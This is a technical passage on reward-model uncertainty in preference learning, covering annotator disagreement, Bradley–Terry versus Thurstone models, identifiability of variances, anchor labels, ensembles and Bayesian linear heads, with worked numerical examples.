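Demonstrations can be ambiguous even when there are many of them. Suppose a person shows a robot how to carry a full cup and always moves slowly. This behaviour fits a reward for not spilling and a reward for moving quietly equally well. With an empty cup, moving fast might earn 2 under the first reward and −2 under the second. If the two are equally likely, moving fast with an empty cup has a mean reward of 0 and a variance of 4. A hundred more demonstrations with a full cup would not change that variance. A single demonstration with an empty cup could remove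 most of it. The uncertainty is epistemic, but reducing it takes demonstrations from a wider range of situations.

The predicted variance should rise only for actions on which the explanations disagree. Caution is reasonable for those actions, although asking the person would be better. Some differences between reward functions don't matter. For example, adding the same constant to every reward changes no decision in a task with a fixed number of steps.

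The remaining case is firm disagreement between groups, which is common in data for language models. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) found that annotators disagreed about which response was better in 39% of the pairs in a dataset called MultiPref and 24% of those in HelpSteer2, excluding pairs with only ties or slight preferences. In one such pair, the prompt asked the model to pretend to be a database server. One response described the server's qualities, and the other displayed a command prompt.

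Zhang and colleagues sorted samples of these disagreements by cause, allowing more than one cause for each. Length contributed to 38% of the MultiPref cases and 44% of the HelpSteer2 cases, while errors in the responses contributed to 14% and 24%, respectively. Underspecified prompts contributed to about a fifth of the cases in each dataset. They conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences rather than from annotators' mistakes.

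The predicted variance should be large here too, and asking more people won't lower it. Instead of being cautious, a policy can sometimes do better by asking what the user meant or answering both readings of the prompt. But an automated judge may give it a lower score for asking. On underspecified prompts, the judge that Zhang and colleagues tested gave clarifying questions an average score of 6.94 out of 10, compared with 8.48 for responses that covered several readings.

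### Hidden context and the Borda count

Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a judgement but isn't an input to the reward model, such as who the annotator is. In their example, a company trains an assistant for college applicants on feedback from its customers, most of whom have high incomes. The high-income customers would rather not see information about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so the assistant learns to mention it less.

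Suppose that 80% of users lose 1 unit of utility from seeing the information and 20% gain 10. The average is 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2, which is better than the 0 from leaving it out. A least-squares fit to ratings of these utilities would recover this average. Comparisons, however, record only which option people prefer, not how much it matters to them. Since only 20% prefer to see the information, a Bradley–Terry model scores it log(0.8/0.2) ≈ 1.39 below leaving it out.

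With more options, the learned scores follow a voting rule called the Borda count, which ranks each option by its average win rate against the others. This follows from the Bradley–Terry loss. At its minimum, the gradient for every score is zero, which requires

Σ s(r(a) − r(c)) = Σ P(a preferred to c)

for each option a. Both sums run over the other options c, and s is the logistic function. The right side is a's average win rate multiplied by the number of other options. The left side is larger for options with higher scores, so the scores and the Borda counts put the options in the same order. The proof assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons of every pair, and a model that can give each option any score.

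This order can differ from the majority's preference. Suppose 60% of people rank three responses A, B, C from best to worst, and 40% rank them B, C, A. A beats B 60 to 40. But A's average win rate is 60%, while B's is 70%, because B gets 40% against A and 100% against C. The reward model therefore scores B above A. Removing C from the data would reverse that order. The 60% could also put A on top by falsely saying they prefer C to B, which would cut B's average to 40%. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that annotators have an incentive to misreport this way. They also prove that no algorithm can always recover the ranking by average utility from comparisons with hidden context, even with unlimited data.

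One proposal is to learn a distribution of utilities for each response, either as a Gaussian trained with the Thurstone loss or as a categorical distribution over a fixed set of utility values. The first test was a synthetic problem whose options were numbers between 0 and 1. Below 0.8, an option's utility equalled the number. From 0.8 upwards, it was either twice the number or zero, depending on a hidden coin flip. An option at 0.9 therefore has an average utility of 0.9 and a Borda count of 0.5, while one at 0.7 has an average utility of 0.7 and a Borda count of 0.8. Ordinary preference learning followed the Borda counts. The learned distributions had a large variance above 0.8, where the coin flip affected utility.

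For real data, they computed the share of the variation in utility that the predicted means explain:

r² = Var[μ] / (Var[μ] + E[σ²])

Siththaranjan and colleagues used chatbot comparisons in which annotators had judged either helpfulness or harmlessness. The Gaussian model's r² was 0.89 on the helpfulness data and 0.77 on the harmlessness data. When they pooled the two without telling the model which was which, it fell to 0.53, as expected if the variance reflects hidden context. The categorical model's r² also fell, from 0.63 on helpfulness and 0.53 on harmlessness to 0.41 on the pooled data. Since both models show the drop but their values differ, the drop is more informative than the exact values. The researchers state that their variance does not represent uncertainty from limited data.

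Penalizing this variance can hurt the minority whose preferences it reflects. In the Pell Grant example, the variance is 0.2 × 0.8 × 11², or about 19.4. Subtracting a tenth of it lowers the mean from 1.2 to −0.7, so a cautious policy would leave out the information despite its average benefit. The variance would be the same if the minority lost 12 instead of gaining 10. A penalty makes more sense when the minority suffers serious harm. Siththaranjan and colleagues used a risk-averse score to make their models less likely to favour harmful responses.

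### Strong opinions and noisy indifference

Suppose half of all raters always give response P a 2, and the other half always give it −2. Nobody has a strong opinion about response Q, but its ratings vary erratically, following a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2. Fitting a Gaussian to either response's ratings gives a mean of 0 and a variance of 4.

Because the two fits are identical, the Thurstone formula gives both P and Q a 31% chance of winning against a response that everyone values at exactly 1. This is right for Q, but P would win 50% of the time, because everyone who values it at 2 would choose it. Asking the same people again would also distinguish the two, since P's raters would repeat their answers, but a reward model trained on pooled, anonymous judgements doesn't receive that information. Finding out which group a user belongs to would be worthwhile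 only for P, because Q's raters don't divide into groups.

A categorical model can represent P's two peaks. Zhang and colleagues tested how well several reward models identified pairs with strong disagreement, measured by AUROC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Models with a single score got between 0.40 and 0.49. A Gaussian model with the Thurstone loss got 0.55 on MultiPref and 0.57 on HelpSteer2, but it was much worse at predicting which response people preferred. A version that also learned from ties and the strength of each preference got 0.62 and 0.58 without becoming worse at predicting preferences. Its variance therefore contains some information about disagreement, but not enough to identify disputed pairs reliably.

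A classifier that predicted the distribution of ratings on a five-point scale did better on HelpSteer2, scoring 0.65. Its ability to represent two peaks may have helped, but it also trained on individual ratings, which contain more information than comparisons.

Ensembles can represent divided opinion too. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) describes ensembles in which the share of members that favour a response is meant to match the share of annotators who do. On four datasets, ensembles of two to four members were better calibrated than a single reward model could be. Disagreement within such an ensemble stands for disagreement between people, so it doesn't necessarily indicate missing data.

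### Where the noise belongs

Researchers also disagree about whether to model the reward itself as random. *RewardUQ* adopts the Bradley–Terry assumption that each response has one fixed reward and only people's choices are random. Under this assumption, the logistic function accounts for all the aleatoric uncertainty, and any uncertainty about the reward is epistemic. With unlimited suitable data, a confidence interval for the difference between two rewards would shrink to a point.

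Mean-variance models such as PURM also put Gaussian noise in the reward itself, and this noise would remain however much data they had.

The case for a fixed reward is that uncertainty about it reflects missing evidence. Penalising that uncertainty discourages actions with too little evidence behind them, without penalising a response just because well-informed people disagree about it. Fang and colleagues object that the Bradley–Terry model can represent disagreement only by moving two scores closer together. A split vote then looks the same as a small difference in quality.

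The two views can make different predictions. Suppose people prefer A to B 70% of the time, B to C 70% of the time, and A to C 99% of the time. This could happen if B is controversial while almost everyone agrees about A and C. In a Bradley–Terry model, a 70% preference means a score difference of 0.85. The first two results put A 1.69 above C, which predicts that people prefer A to C only 84% of the time. A Thurstone model can match all three results with means of 1.04, 0.52 and 0 and variances of 0.1, 0.88 and 0.1. More data would not fix the Bradley–Terry model's error, which comes from assuming the same noise for every response.

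The statement in *RewardUQ* that reward uncertainty is purely epistemic therefore follows from the Bradley–Terry assumption and is not an empirical finding. The two approaches are also compatible, since an ensemble of Gaussian models can estimate aleatoric uncertainty by averaging the members' variances and epistemic uncertainty from the spread of their means. Hahami and colleagues' argument about reward hacking supports using the epistemic part.

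### Other quantities called reward variance

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses "reward variance" to mean the spread of scores across a policy's responses to one prompt. A reward model has this kind of variance even if it doesn't output an uncertainty estimate. When the variance is low, the likely responses all get nearly the same score, so the policy receives little information about which to favour. The paper proves that, as the variance falls, the time needed to raise the expected reward by a given amount grows at least in proportion to the variance to the power −1/3.

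In one experiment, a 2.8-billion-parameter language model was trained with several reward models, and a stronger reward model served as the true reward. After one pass through the prompts, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with the reward model's accuracy on the policy's own responses. The negative correlation partly reflects a reward model designed to rank every pair correctly while barely separating the scores, which raised the true reward more slowly than less accurate models did.

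For a Gaussian reward model, the law of total variance connects this quantity to σ². The variance of the reward for a randomly sampled response is

Var_y[μ(x, y)] + E_y[σ²(x, y)]

The first term is the spread that Razin and colleagues study, and the second is the average predicted variance. A penalty on σ² can also reduce the spread. If two responses have means of 2 and 1 and variances of 1 and 0, subtracting the variance gives both an effective reward of 1, so the reward no longer pushes the policy toward either response.

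Variance can also refer to differences between objectives for a single response. Montero, Jurczyk and Dhingra (2026), in *RVPO*, score each response on several criteria and standardise the scores to get Z₁, …, Z_M. They combine them with a soft minimum:

−(1/k) log[(1/M) Σ exp(−k Zⱼ)] ≈ mean(Z) − (k/2) Var(Z)

The approximation holds when the differences between the scores are small relative to 1/k. Low scores on some criteria then count for more than equally high scores on others. The variance can be large even if every score is exactly right, although the formula looks like a penalty for uncertainty.

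On HealthBench, a test of medical responses, Montero and colleagues' 14-billion-parameter model scored 0.254 with the soft minimum at its best point in training, compared with 0.207 for a method that averages the criteria. By the end of training, the scores had fallen to 0.217 and 0.042. But the soft minimum doesn't reduce the influence of unreliable scores. When Montero and colleagues added random errors to one criterion in a test on a smaller model, the soft minimum gave that criterion 19% more weight than an equal share.

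Sampling responses at random creates a different kind of risk. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains a policy to improve its conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average outcome within a chosen worst fraction of its responses. The paper treats the reward function as fixed, so outcomes vary only because the policy can produce different responses to the same prompt. Suppose 90% of a policy's responses have a reward of 1, and the other 10% are harmful and have a reward of −5. The expected reward is 0.4, and the CVaR for the worst tenth is −5. If the rewards are already correct, more human judgements would not change these figures, but the policy could avoid the risk by never producing the harmful responses. A policy that always gives the same response to a prompt has no sampling risk, though the reward of that response may still be very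 uncertain.

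## Why comparisons alone cannot determine the variance

Numerical ratings come with a unit. If people score responses on a five-point scale, a predicted standard deviation of 1 means that ratings typically vary by about a point. A comparison records only which response someone preferred, so it provides no unit. The Bradley–Terry model supplies one by assuming noise of a fixed size. A Gaussian reward model has to learn the size of the noise, which comparisons alone can't determine.

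### Shifting and stretching the rewards

Fang and colleagues prove that two changes to a Gaussian reward model leave every preference probability as it was. One adds the same constant b to every mean. The other multiplies every mean and every standard deviation by the same positive number c. Both results follow from Thurstone's formula:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = Φ((μ₁ − μ₂) / √(σ₁² + σ₂²))

Adding b changes the numerator to (μ₁ + b) − (μ₂ + b), which still equals μ₁ − μ₂, and the denominator doesn't involve the means. Multiplying by c changes the fraction to

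(cμ₁ − cμ₂) / √(c²σ₁² + c²σ₂²) = c(μ₁ − μ₂) / (c√(σ₁² + σ₂²))

and c cancels. The training loss depends on the model only through these probabilities, so it is the same for every b and c, however much data there is.

Suppose two responses have mean rewards that differ by 1 and variances of 0.5 each. The total variance is 1, so the response with the higher mean is preferred with probability Φ(1), or 84%. Doubling the means and standard deviations gives a difference of 2 and variances of 2 each. The total variance is then 4, and 2/√4 is 1, so the probability is still 84%. The two models rank responses identically, but a policy that subtracts a multiple of the variance from the mean could choose differently under each, because the means have doubled and the variances have quadrupled.

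Annotators normally compare two responses to the same prompt, so b and c can differ from prompt to prompt. Doubling the means and standard deviations for only one prompt would not change any probability. A larger variance on that prompt therefore need not mean that people found its responses more ambiguous. A network that shares weights across prompts can't make such changes freely, which limits the problem in practice, but this limit comes from the network's design rather than from the judgements.

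PURM's extra logistic noise has a fixed size, so an exact rescaling is impossible, but an approximate one exists. The logistic function s(z) is close to Φ(z/1.7), so PURM's preference probability is roughly Φ(m/√(V + 2.9)), where m is the mean gap and V is the variance of the gap. A mean gap of 1 with V = 4 and a mean gap of 2 with V = 24.7 both give a probability of about 65%.

Psychometricians knew of this kind of problem long before reward models existed. In *Remarks on the Identifiability of Thurstonian Ranking Models*, Tsai (2000) describes it as well known that paired comparisons don't determine a unique version of Thurstone's model, whether the variances are equal or unequal. Tsai shows that rankings also fail to distinguish some covariance structures, and works out which ones are equivalent to Thurstone's.

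### What one comparison can reveal

Fixing the zero point and the unit would still leave the variances of individual responses undetermined. Li and colleagues point out that a single pair constrains only the sum of its two variances. With a mean gap of 1, variances of 0.5 and 0.5 give the same 84% probability that the higher-mean response is preferred as variances of 0.9 and 0.1. The loss also has the same gradient for both variances, so if an ambiguous response unexpectedly beats a clear one, training pushes both variances up equally.

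The model can learn which response is ambiguous only by sharing weights across many pairs. If responses with a certain feature win and lose erratically against many other responses, a larger variance for that feature can explain the pattern.

When two responses have the same mean reward, the probability that one is preferred over the other is 50% whatever their variances, so the gradient with respect to the variances is zero. A 50–50 vote could come from two responses that nobody feels strongly about or from two that some people love and others hate.

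Small gaps are almost as uninformative. With a gap of 0.1, quadrupling the total variance from 1 to 4 lowers the preference probability from 54% to 52%. The standard error of a vote share near one half is 0.5/√n, so detecting this difference at two standard errors takes about 2,500 votes, and most HelpSteer2 pairs have three to five. Evenly split votes therefore provide very little information about the variance, even though they look like the clearest evidence of ambiguity.

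Li and colleagues use penalties to set the zero point and unit that comparisons leave undetermined. Their loss penalises large variances, small gaps and the square of each mean, the last of which keeps the scores centred near zero. The penalties on variances and means push the scale down, while the penalty on small gaps pushes it up, so the unit depends partly on the penalty weights the engineers chose.

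The image generator's training uses each variance only relative to the others. It takes the reciprocal of each standard deviation and divides it by the average reciprocal for images at the same stage of generation. Multiplying every standard deviation by a constant c leaves this ratio unchanged. The ratio is enough for methods that use only the relative reliability of scores, but it doesn't give the variance a meaning in reward units.

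### Three or more responses

Comparing more responses helps, but pairwise comparisons of three responses still don't determine the variances. The Thurstone model fitted earlier to the 70%, 70% and 99% preferences among A, B and C had means of 1.04, 0.52 and 0 and variances of 0.1, 0.88 and 0.1. Means of 1.04, 0.55 and 0 with variances of 0, 0.89 and 0.2 fit those preferences just as well. The two solutions differ by more than scale, since A's variance falls to 0, C's doubles and B's hardly changes.

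Three responses have three means and three variances. Fixing the zero point and unit of the reward scale leaves four unknowns, but the three pairs give only three probabilities. Four responses leave six unknowns after the same step and give six probabilities, but if the means are equal, the comparisons still cannot determine the variances.

Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Correlated Reward Models*, study the more general case in which utilities can be correlated. They prove that with three or more responses, pairwise choices can't determine the means and covariances, even after the zero point and unit are fixed. For instance, when all the means are equal, each response in a pair is chosen half the time, whatever the covariance matrix.

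Asking people to pick the best of three responses provides the information about variance that pairwise comparisons lack. Suppose three responses have independent utilities with mean 0 and variances 4, 1 and 1. Each response would still win half of its pairwise comparisons. But the one with the larger variance has the highest utility about 40% of the time, and each of the others about 30%. With equal variances, each would win a third of the time. A response with a larger variance is more likely to rank first, and also more likely to rank last.

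Cherapanamjeri and colleagues prove that best-of-three choices determine the means and covariances of Gaussian utilities, apart from an overall scale and any amount added to every utility at once. That amount can be random. For example, if a rater's good mood raises the utility of every response equally, it affects no choice. If the utilities are independent, the choices determine the ratios between their variances, but not their absolute sizes.

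### A noise scale for each prompt

The same ambiguity affects the prompt-level noise scale in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*. The preference probability is s((r₁ − r₂)/q), where s is the logistic function and q is the noise scale. A reward gap of 1 with q = 1 and a gap of 2 with q = 2 both give a probability of 73%, so comparisons determine only the ratio of the gap to the scale.

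The paper also uses labels of preference strength, such as "slightly better" or "much better", and converts each strength into a fixed margin in reward units. One version of its training score is

(r₁ − r₂ − margin) / q

where y₁ is the preferred response. The paper proves exactly when such scores, if known, would determine q. Suppose people prefer A to B, B to C and A to C, with margins of 1, 1 and 2. The numbers 2, 1 and 0 for A, B and C reproduce these margins as differences. Subtracting those numbers from the three rewards removes the margins from the formula, and the adjusted rewards can again stretch along with q.

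If the margins for A–B, B–C and A–C are all 1, no rewards can match them, because A would have to be both 1 and 2 above C. Adding the scores for A–B and B–C and subtracting the score for A–C cancels the rewards and leaves −1/q. If the result is −0.5, q must be 2.

Real data rarely allow this calculation. Annotators' labels don't reveal the scores, and most prompts in the paper's training data have only one pair of responses. The method therefore fits one network that predicts q from features of the prompt. Before fitting this network, the method trains five auxiliary language models, each on four-fifths of the prompts, and uses each model to estimate reward gaps for the remaining fifth. The network then learns q from the mismatch between these gaps and the margins. Its outputs must lie between 0.5 and 2 and have a geometric mean of 1.

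These constraints set a unit but don't guarantee that differences in q reflect differences in noise. In the paper's example, two prompts have the same mismatch, 0.55, but raising one scale and lowering the other still reduces the loss. The paper also shows that differences in how much response lengths vary can produce different scales on their own.

A scale can be useful without this guarantee. In direct preference optimisation, the language model learns from comparisons without a separate reward model. An 8-billion-parameter model trained with the learned scale, the margins and a correction for response length beat the standard method on 65.3% of 800 test prompts, as scored by a separate reward model. With the scale q fixed at 1, it won on 56.6%. The gain suggests that learning q helps training, but it doesn't establish that q measures annotators' uncertainty.

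### A noise scale for each annotator

Information about annotators can separate some of the noise from the rewards. In Liu and colleagues' model, two annotators who judge the same pair see the same reward gap, so their scales can be compared. The choice rates of 88% and 62% in the earlier example correspond to log-odds of about 2 and 0.5, so the first annotator's scale is about four times as large as the second's, whatever the gap. But doubling both scales and halving every reward would give the same probabilities, so the comparisons still don't determine the unit of reward.

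Liu and colleagues supply one by writing the annotator's scale as

ψ₀(x) + γ · ψ(x)

where x describes the annotator, ψ₀ and ψ are functions chosen in advance, and γ is learned. Their proof requires that ψ₀ is not zero everywhere. For example, the scale could be 1 + γ × years of experience. Doubling it would give 2 + 2γ × years, which the formula doesn't allow. An annotator with no experience then has a scale of 1 by definition, and this sets the unit for the rewards.

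In simulations that matched these assumptions, 95% confidence intervals contained the true parameters about 95% of the time. But the intervals were wide in small samples. With 200 comparisons, they averaged 2.5 in length, although the true values were all between 0.25 and 0.5.

This approach determines how reliable annotators are relative to one another, but it doesn't give each response its own variance. If an annotator finds one response clear and another confusing, the model still applies the same scale to both. Many datasets also omit the annotator information the approach needs.

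### Two quality thresholds

Fang and colleagues obtain a variance for each response by adding labels for single responses. These anchor labels record whether a response's utility exceeds a low threshold τ₁ and a high threshold τ₂, which sorts responses into bad, normal and good. If the utility is Gaussian, the probability that it exceeds a threshold τ is Φ((μ − τ)/σ).

Let p₁ and p₂ be the probabilities of clearing the low and high thresholds, and let z₁ = Φ⁻¹(p₁) and z₂ = Φ⁻¹(p₂). Each z is the number of standard deviations by which the mean exceeds the threshold, so

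μ − τ₁ = σz₁

μ − τ₂ = σz₂

Subtracting the second equation from the first removes μ and gives

σ = (τ₂ − τ₁) / (z₁ − z₂)

μ = τ₂ + σz₂

The lower threshold is always easier to clear, so z₁ is larger than z₂ and there is exactly one solution.

Suppose the thresholds are −1 and 1, and a response clears the low one with probability 0.977 and the high one with probability 0.5. Then z₁ is 2 and z₂ is 0, so the standard deviation is 2/2 = 1 and the mean is 1. If the probabilities are instead 0.841 and 0.5, z₁ is 1 and z₂ is still 0, so the standard deviation is 2 and the mean is again 1. The high threshold alone could not distinguish these responses, because each clears it half the time.

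The numbers assigned to the thresholds are a convention. Setting them to −10 and 10 instead of −1 and 1 would make every mean and standard deviation ten times as large. But the same thresholds apply to every prompt, so the variances can be compared across prompts.

Thresholds that are close together require more data. With thresholds of 0.9 and 1, the two responses above would exceed the lower one 54% and 52% of the time, a difference that would take thousands of labels to detect. Very low or very high thresholds are also uninformative, because nearly every response falls on the same side.

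The training loss is the usual loss on comparisons plus 0.1 times the loss on the anchor labels. Fang and colleagues prove that the estimated means and standard deviations approach the true ones as both datasets grow, and that the smaller dataset limits the accuracy. The guarantee weakens quickly as the number of features increases. For moderately smooth functions of 10 features (smoothness 2 in their notation), halving the error bound takes about 128 times as much data. Language models use thousands of features, so the theorem offers little assurance about the accuracy of any particular reward model.

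The simulations used invented prompts and responses with known means and standard deviations. The model with two anchors recovered both, and it still clearly outperformed the plain Gaussian model when 40% of the anchor labels were wrong.

### Tests on datasets with split votes

Fang and colleagues then trained Llama models on four datasets with divided votes, after dropping exact ties. The votes come from people in MultiPref, HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, and from ten existing reward models in PersonalLLM.

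None of these datasets has anchor labels, so the researchers generated them with three automated judges. The judges were the Skywork reward model and two DeepSeek language models that rated six qualities, including factual correctness and completeness. The thresholds were the 25th and 75th percentiles of each judge's scores.

The anchor labels depart substantially from the theory, whose proof assumes that each label comes from the same varying utility that produces people's choices. Under that assumption, a divisive response would clear a threshold with some people and fail with others. But the labels came from an automated judge that gave each response one score. If a network could predict those scores perfectly, training on the anchor labels would push the standard deviation towards zero, however much people disagreed. The variance learned from these labels may therefore partly reflect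 how hard the judge's scores are to predict.

The table gives the percentage of RewardBench pairs that each model ranked correctly. The two Bradley–Terry columns differ in whether training used the share of votes for each response or only the majority's choice. The last column gives the range across the three judges.

| Dataset and model size | Bradley–Terry, vote shares | Bradley–Terry, majority | Plain Gaussian | Gaussian with anchors |
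|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref, 1B | 44.7 | 58.6 | 48.1 | 55.6–67.0 |
| MultiPref, 3B | 71.7 | 75.9 | 73.2 | 78.4–82.1 |
| MultiPref, 8B | 72.6 | 69.0 | 78.3 | 80.7–83.1 |
| HelpSteer2, 1B | 72.2 | 73.5 | 68.7 | 72.7–74.9 |
| HelpSteer2, 8B | 87.1 | 85.1 | 88.2 | 87.6–88.8 |
| HelpSteer3, 1B | 69.1 | 64.8 | 65.7 | 70.0–71.6 |
| HelpSteer3, 3B | 79.4 | 77.7 | 78.7 | 79.9–83.8 |
| PersonalLLM, 1B | 71.3 | 68.6 | 70.6 | 70.3–71.7 |

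Without anchors, the Gaussian model was sometimes better than Bradley–Terry and sometimes worse. Anchors helped most on MultiPref and made little difference on PersonalLLM or on HelpSteer2 with the largest model.

Anchoring also weakened the correlation between the predicted mean and standard deviation, which was strong in the plain Gaussian model trained on HelpSteer2. Fang and colleagues interpret this as separating quality from uncertainty. Shifting or stretching all the rewards wouldn't change the correlation, so the anchors must have done more than set a zero point and a unit. But we don't know the correct correlation for real responses, and a weaker one isn't necessarily closer to it.

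### Identification or extra supervision

Fixing the zero point and unit alone can't explain the accuracy gains, because shifting or stretching the rewards leaves every ranking and preference probability unchanged. Anchors could still help by determining how the variance is divided between responses, which may improve predictions for new pairs, or by making training easier. They also give the model new information about which responses are good.

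That information came from strong judges. On RewardBench, the Skywork judge alone ranked 93.1% of pairs correctly, and the DeepSeek judges ranked 86.1% and 81.7% correctly. The 3-billion-parameter Bradley–Terry model trained on MultiPref ranked 71.7% correctly. Even a crude three-way label from a much better judge could improve such a model if the variance contributed nothing.

Results on a second benchmark, PPE-P, are consistent with supervision playing a large role. The weaker DeepSeek judge scored 57.6% there, below the 59.3% of the same Bradley–Terry model. Adding that judge's labels to the Gaussian model gave 58.2%, so the large gain seen on RewardBench did not occur on PPE-P.

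The 8-billion-parameter Bradley–Terry model trained on HelpSteer2 scored 60.4% on PPE-P, and the two DeepSeek judges scored 59.3% and 57.6%. Gaussian models of the same size, trained on the same data with those judges' labels, scored 61.8% and 61.3%. These scores are slightly better than those of Bradley–Terry or the judges alone, so the judges' supervision may not explain all of the improvement. However, combining two imperfect sources of information could produce this improvement even without a better estimate of the variance.

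A Bradley–Terry model trained on the same anchor labels would help separate these explanations. Its fixed noise implies a probability of exceeding each threshold, so it could learn from the three categories without predicting a variance. Fang and colleagues' baselines don't include such a model.

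## Estimating uncertainty from limited data, and testing the estimates

Anchor labels can help show how much people's judgements of a response vary, but a reward model can also be wrong because it has learned from too few judgements of similar responses. Researchers estimate this epistemic uncertainty from how much the score varies across models that fit the training data about equally well. They either train several such models or calculate a distribution over one model's weights.

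### Disagreement between ensemble members

An ensemble of K reward models gives each action K scores, r₁ to r_K. Their mean and variance are

μ̂ = (r₁ + … + r_K) / K

σ̂² = [(r₁ − μ̂)² + … + (r_K − μ̂)²] / (K − 1)

If five models score a response 0.2, 0.6, 1.0, 1.4 and 1.8, the mean is 1.0 and the variance is 1.6/4 = 0.4. We divide by K − 1, where K is the number of models, because the scores lie closer to their own average than to the average of all the models one could have trained.

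The members of an ensemble have to differ, so in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* each one starts with different random weights in its final layer and trains on a different sample, in which every comparison counts either twice or not at all. Training many large models takes a lot of compute, so ensemble members often share most of the network. Banerjee and colleagues put ten scoring heads on one base model, which returns ten scores in a single pass. Another option is low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the base model and trains a small set of added weights for each member.

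Training on comparisons doesn't fix the zero point of each ensemble member's scores. If one member scores two responses 2 and 1 and another scores them 102 and 101, both predict the same preference, yet the variance of the first response's score is 5,000. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, remove this variance by adding a small penalty on (r(x, y₁) + r(x, y₂))² during training. The penalty is lowest when the two scores sum to zero, so both members' scores end up near 0.5 and −0.5 and the variance nearly disappears. *RewardUQ* uses the same penalty and warns that practitioners often overlook it. Members trained on numerical ratings don't need it, because the ratings already fix the zero point.

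Even with centred scores, a small ensemble gives a very rough estimate of the variance. For Gaussian scores from K members, the relative error of σ̂² is √(2/(K − 1)), which Hahami and colleagues calculate as about 71% for five members. It falls to 47% with ten members, and reaching 10% would take 201. If the true variance is 1, about one in 40 five-member estimates falls below 0.12. If a policy tries 1,000 such responses, the members will agree this closely by chance on about 25 of them on average, and an optimiser that favours agreement will select those.

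Adding models to an ensemble doesn't expose an error that they all make. If a response is worth 0 and three models score it 2.9, 3.0 and 3.1, their standard deviation is 0.1 and their average error is 3. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that averaging more models cancels their independent errors, but that if they share a bias, the resulting policy approaches the best one for the biased average.

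To test how much ensemble members have in common, Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained five language models at each size, differing only in random seed, and fine-tuned each one into five reward models. The 25 reward models of each size were almost equally accurate on two preference datasets, with a standard deviation of at most 0.8 percentage points. Yet when two models with different pretraining each picked the best of 16 responses, they chose differently more than half the time. Models with the same pretraining overrated one another's choices, so an ensemble fine-tuned from a single base model probably understates the uncertainty.

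*Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles* (2024) adds a training term that pushes the ensemble's five LoRA members apart, to try to create the missing variety. Without that term, the ensemble's uncertainty rose steeply as the policy's KL divergence from its starting point went from 0 to 50. The ensemble was then poor at distinguishing good responses from those of over-optimised policies, whose divergence was roughly 50 to 100. With the term, uncertainty rose gradually as optimisation continued.

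### A Gaussian distribution over the final weights

A Bayesian linear head needs only one reward model. Its score is the usual weighted sum θᵀz, where z is the base network's feature vector (h in the earlier formulas). The network stays fixed, and only the weights θ are treated as uncertain.

Let dᵢ be the preferred response's features minus the rejected one's in comparison i. Assume before seeing any data that each weight is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1/λ. Apart from a constant, the negative logarithm of the posterior (the distribution of θ given the data) is

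J(θ) = Σ −log s(θᵀdᵢ) + (λ/2) θᵀθ

where s is the logistic function. The sum is the Bradley–Terry loss, and the other term comes from the initial assumption about θ. Ordinary training finds the weights θ̂ that minimise J. The slope of J is zero there, so close to θ̂

J(θ) ≈ J(θ̂) + ½ (θ − θ̂)ᵀ H (θ − θ̂)

Here H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of J at θ̂. The posterior is proportional to exp(−J), and replacing J with this quadratic gives a Gaussian with mean θ̂ and covariance H⁻¹, called the Laplace approximation. Where J curves steeply, the data rule out most other values of θ, so the variance is small.

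The second derivative of −log s(a) is s(a)(1 − s(a)), which gives

H = Σ wᵢ dᵢdᵢᵀ + λI, with wᵢ = s(θ̂ᵀdᵢ)(1 − s(θ̂ᵀdᵢ))

The weight wᵢ is 0.25 for a pair that the model considers even and about 0.01 for one it predicts with 99% confidence. A weighted sum of jointly Gaussian quantities is itself Gaussian, so the score of an action with features z has mean θ̂ᵀz and standard deviation

u = √(zᵀH⁻¹z)

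Suppose there are two features, one for how clear a response is and one for how much code it contains. In each of 100 training comparisons, one response is one unit clearer than the other and neither contains code. People choose the clearer one 74 times. With λ = 1, the best weights are about 1 for clarity and 0 for code. Each wᵢ is then 0.197, so the diagonal entries of H are 100 × 0.197 + 1 = 20.7 for clarity and 1 for code. The other entries are 0.

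A clear response without code has features (1, 0), so its u is √(1/20.7) = 0.22. A clear response with code has features (1, 1), so its u is √(1/20.7 + 1) = 1.02. Both have a mean of 1. If we add 100 comparisons in which the responses differ by one unit of code and people split evenly, the second diagonal entry of H rises to 26 and the u of the response with code falls to 0.29. The split votes reduce the uncertainty because they are good evidence that code makes no difference on average.

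For a feature that never varied in training, u depends entirely on λ. *RewardUQ* tried values of λ from 0.001 to 0.1, which give a u of about 32 and 3, respectively, for one unit of such a feature. The ranking of actions by uncertainty can therefore be sensible even though the values of u are close to arbitrary. *RewardUQ* also leaves out the weights wᵢ, which reduces the computation needed to update H when new comparisons arrive. H then depends only on which features differed in the training pairs, not on what people chose.

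The linear head also represents errors that two responses share. For example, responses with features (1, 1) and (0, 1) each have a u of about 1 because of the code, but the difference between their scores depends only on the feature difference (1, 0), for which the formula gives 0.22. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) applies the formula this way, subtracting the average features of a group of responses before computing the standard deviation. Chu and Ghahramani's Gaussian process also represented shared errors, which a network with two outputs per response cannot do.

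Engineers can add these uncertainty estimates to a finished reward model. The method in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) covers only the scoring head, which has about 512 weights, and leaves the language model unchanged. *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2024) applies the Gaussian approximation to LoRA weights throughout the network, so the features are uncertain too. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (Duan, Rong and colleagues, 2026) restricts both the features and the final weights to non-negative values and replaces the Gaussian with Weibull distributions, which cover only positive numbers. The random features are meant to capture ambiguity in the judgements, and the random weights the model's uncertainty.

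### Novel actions with familiar features

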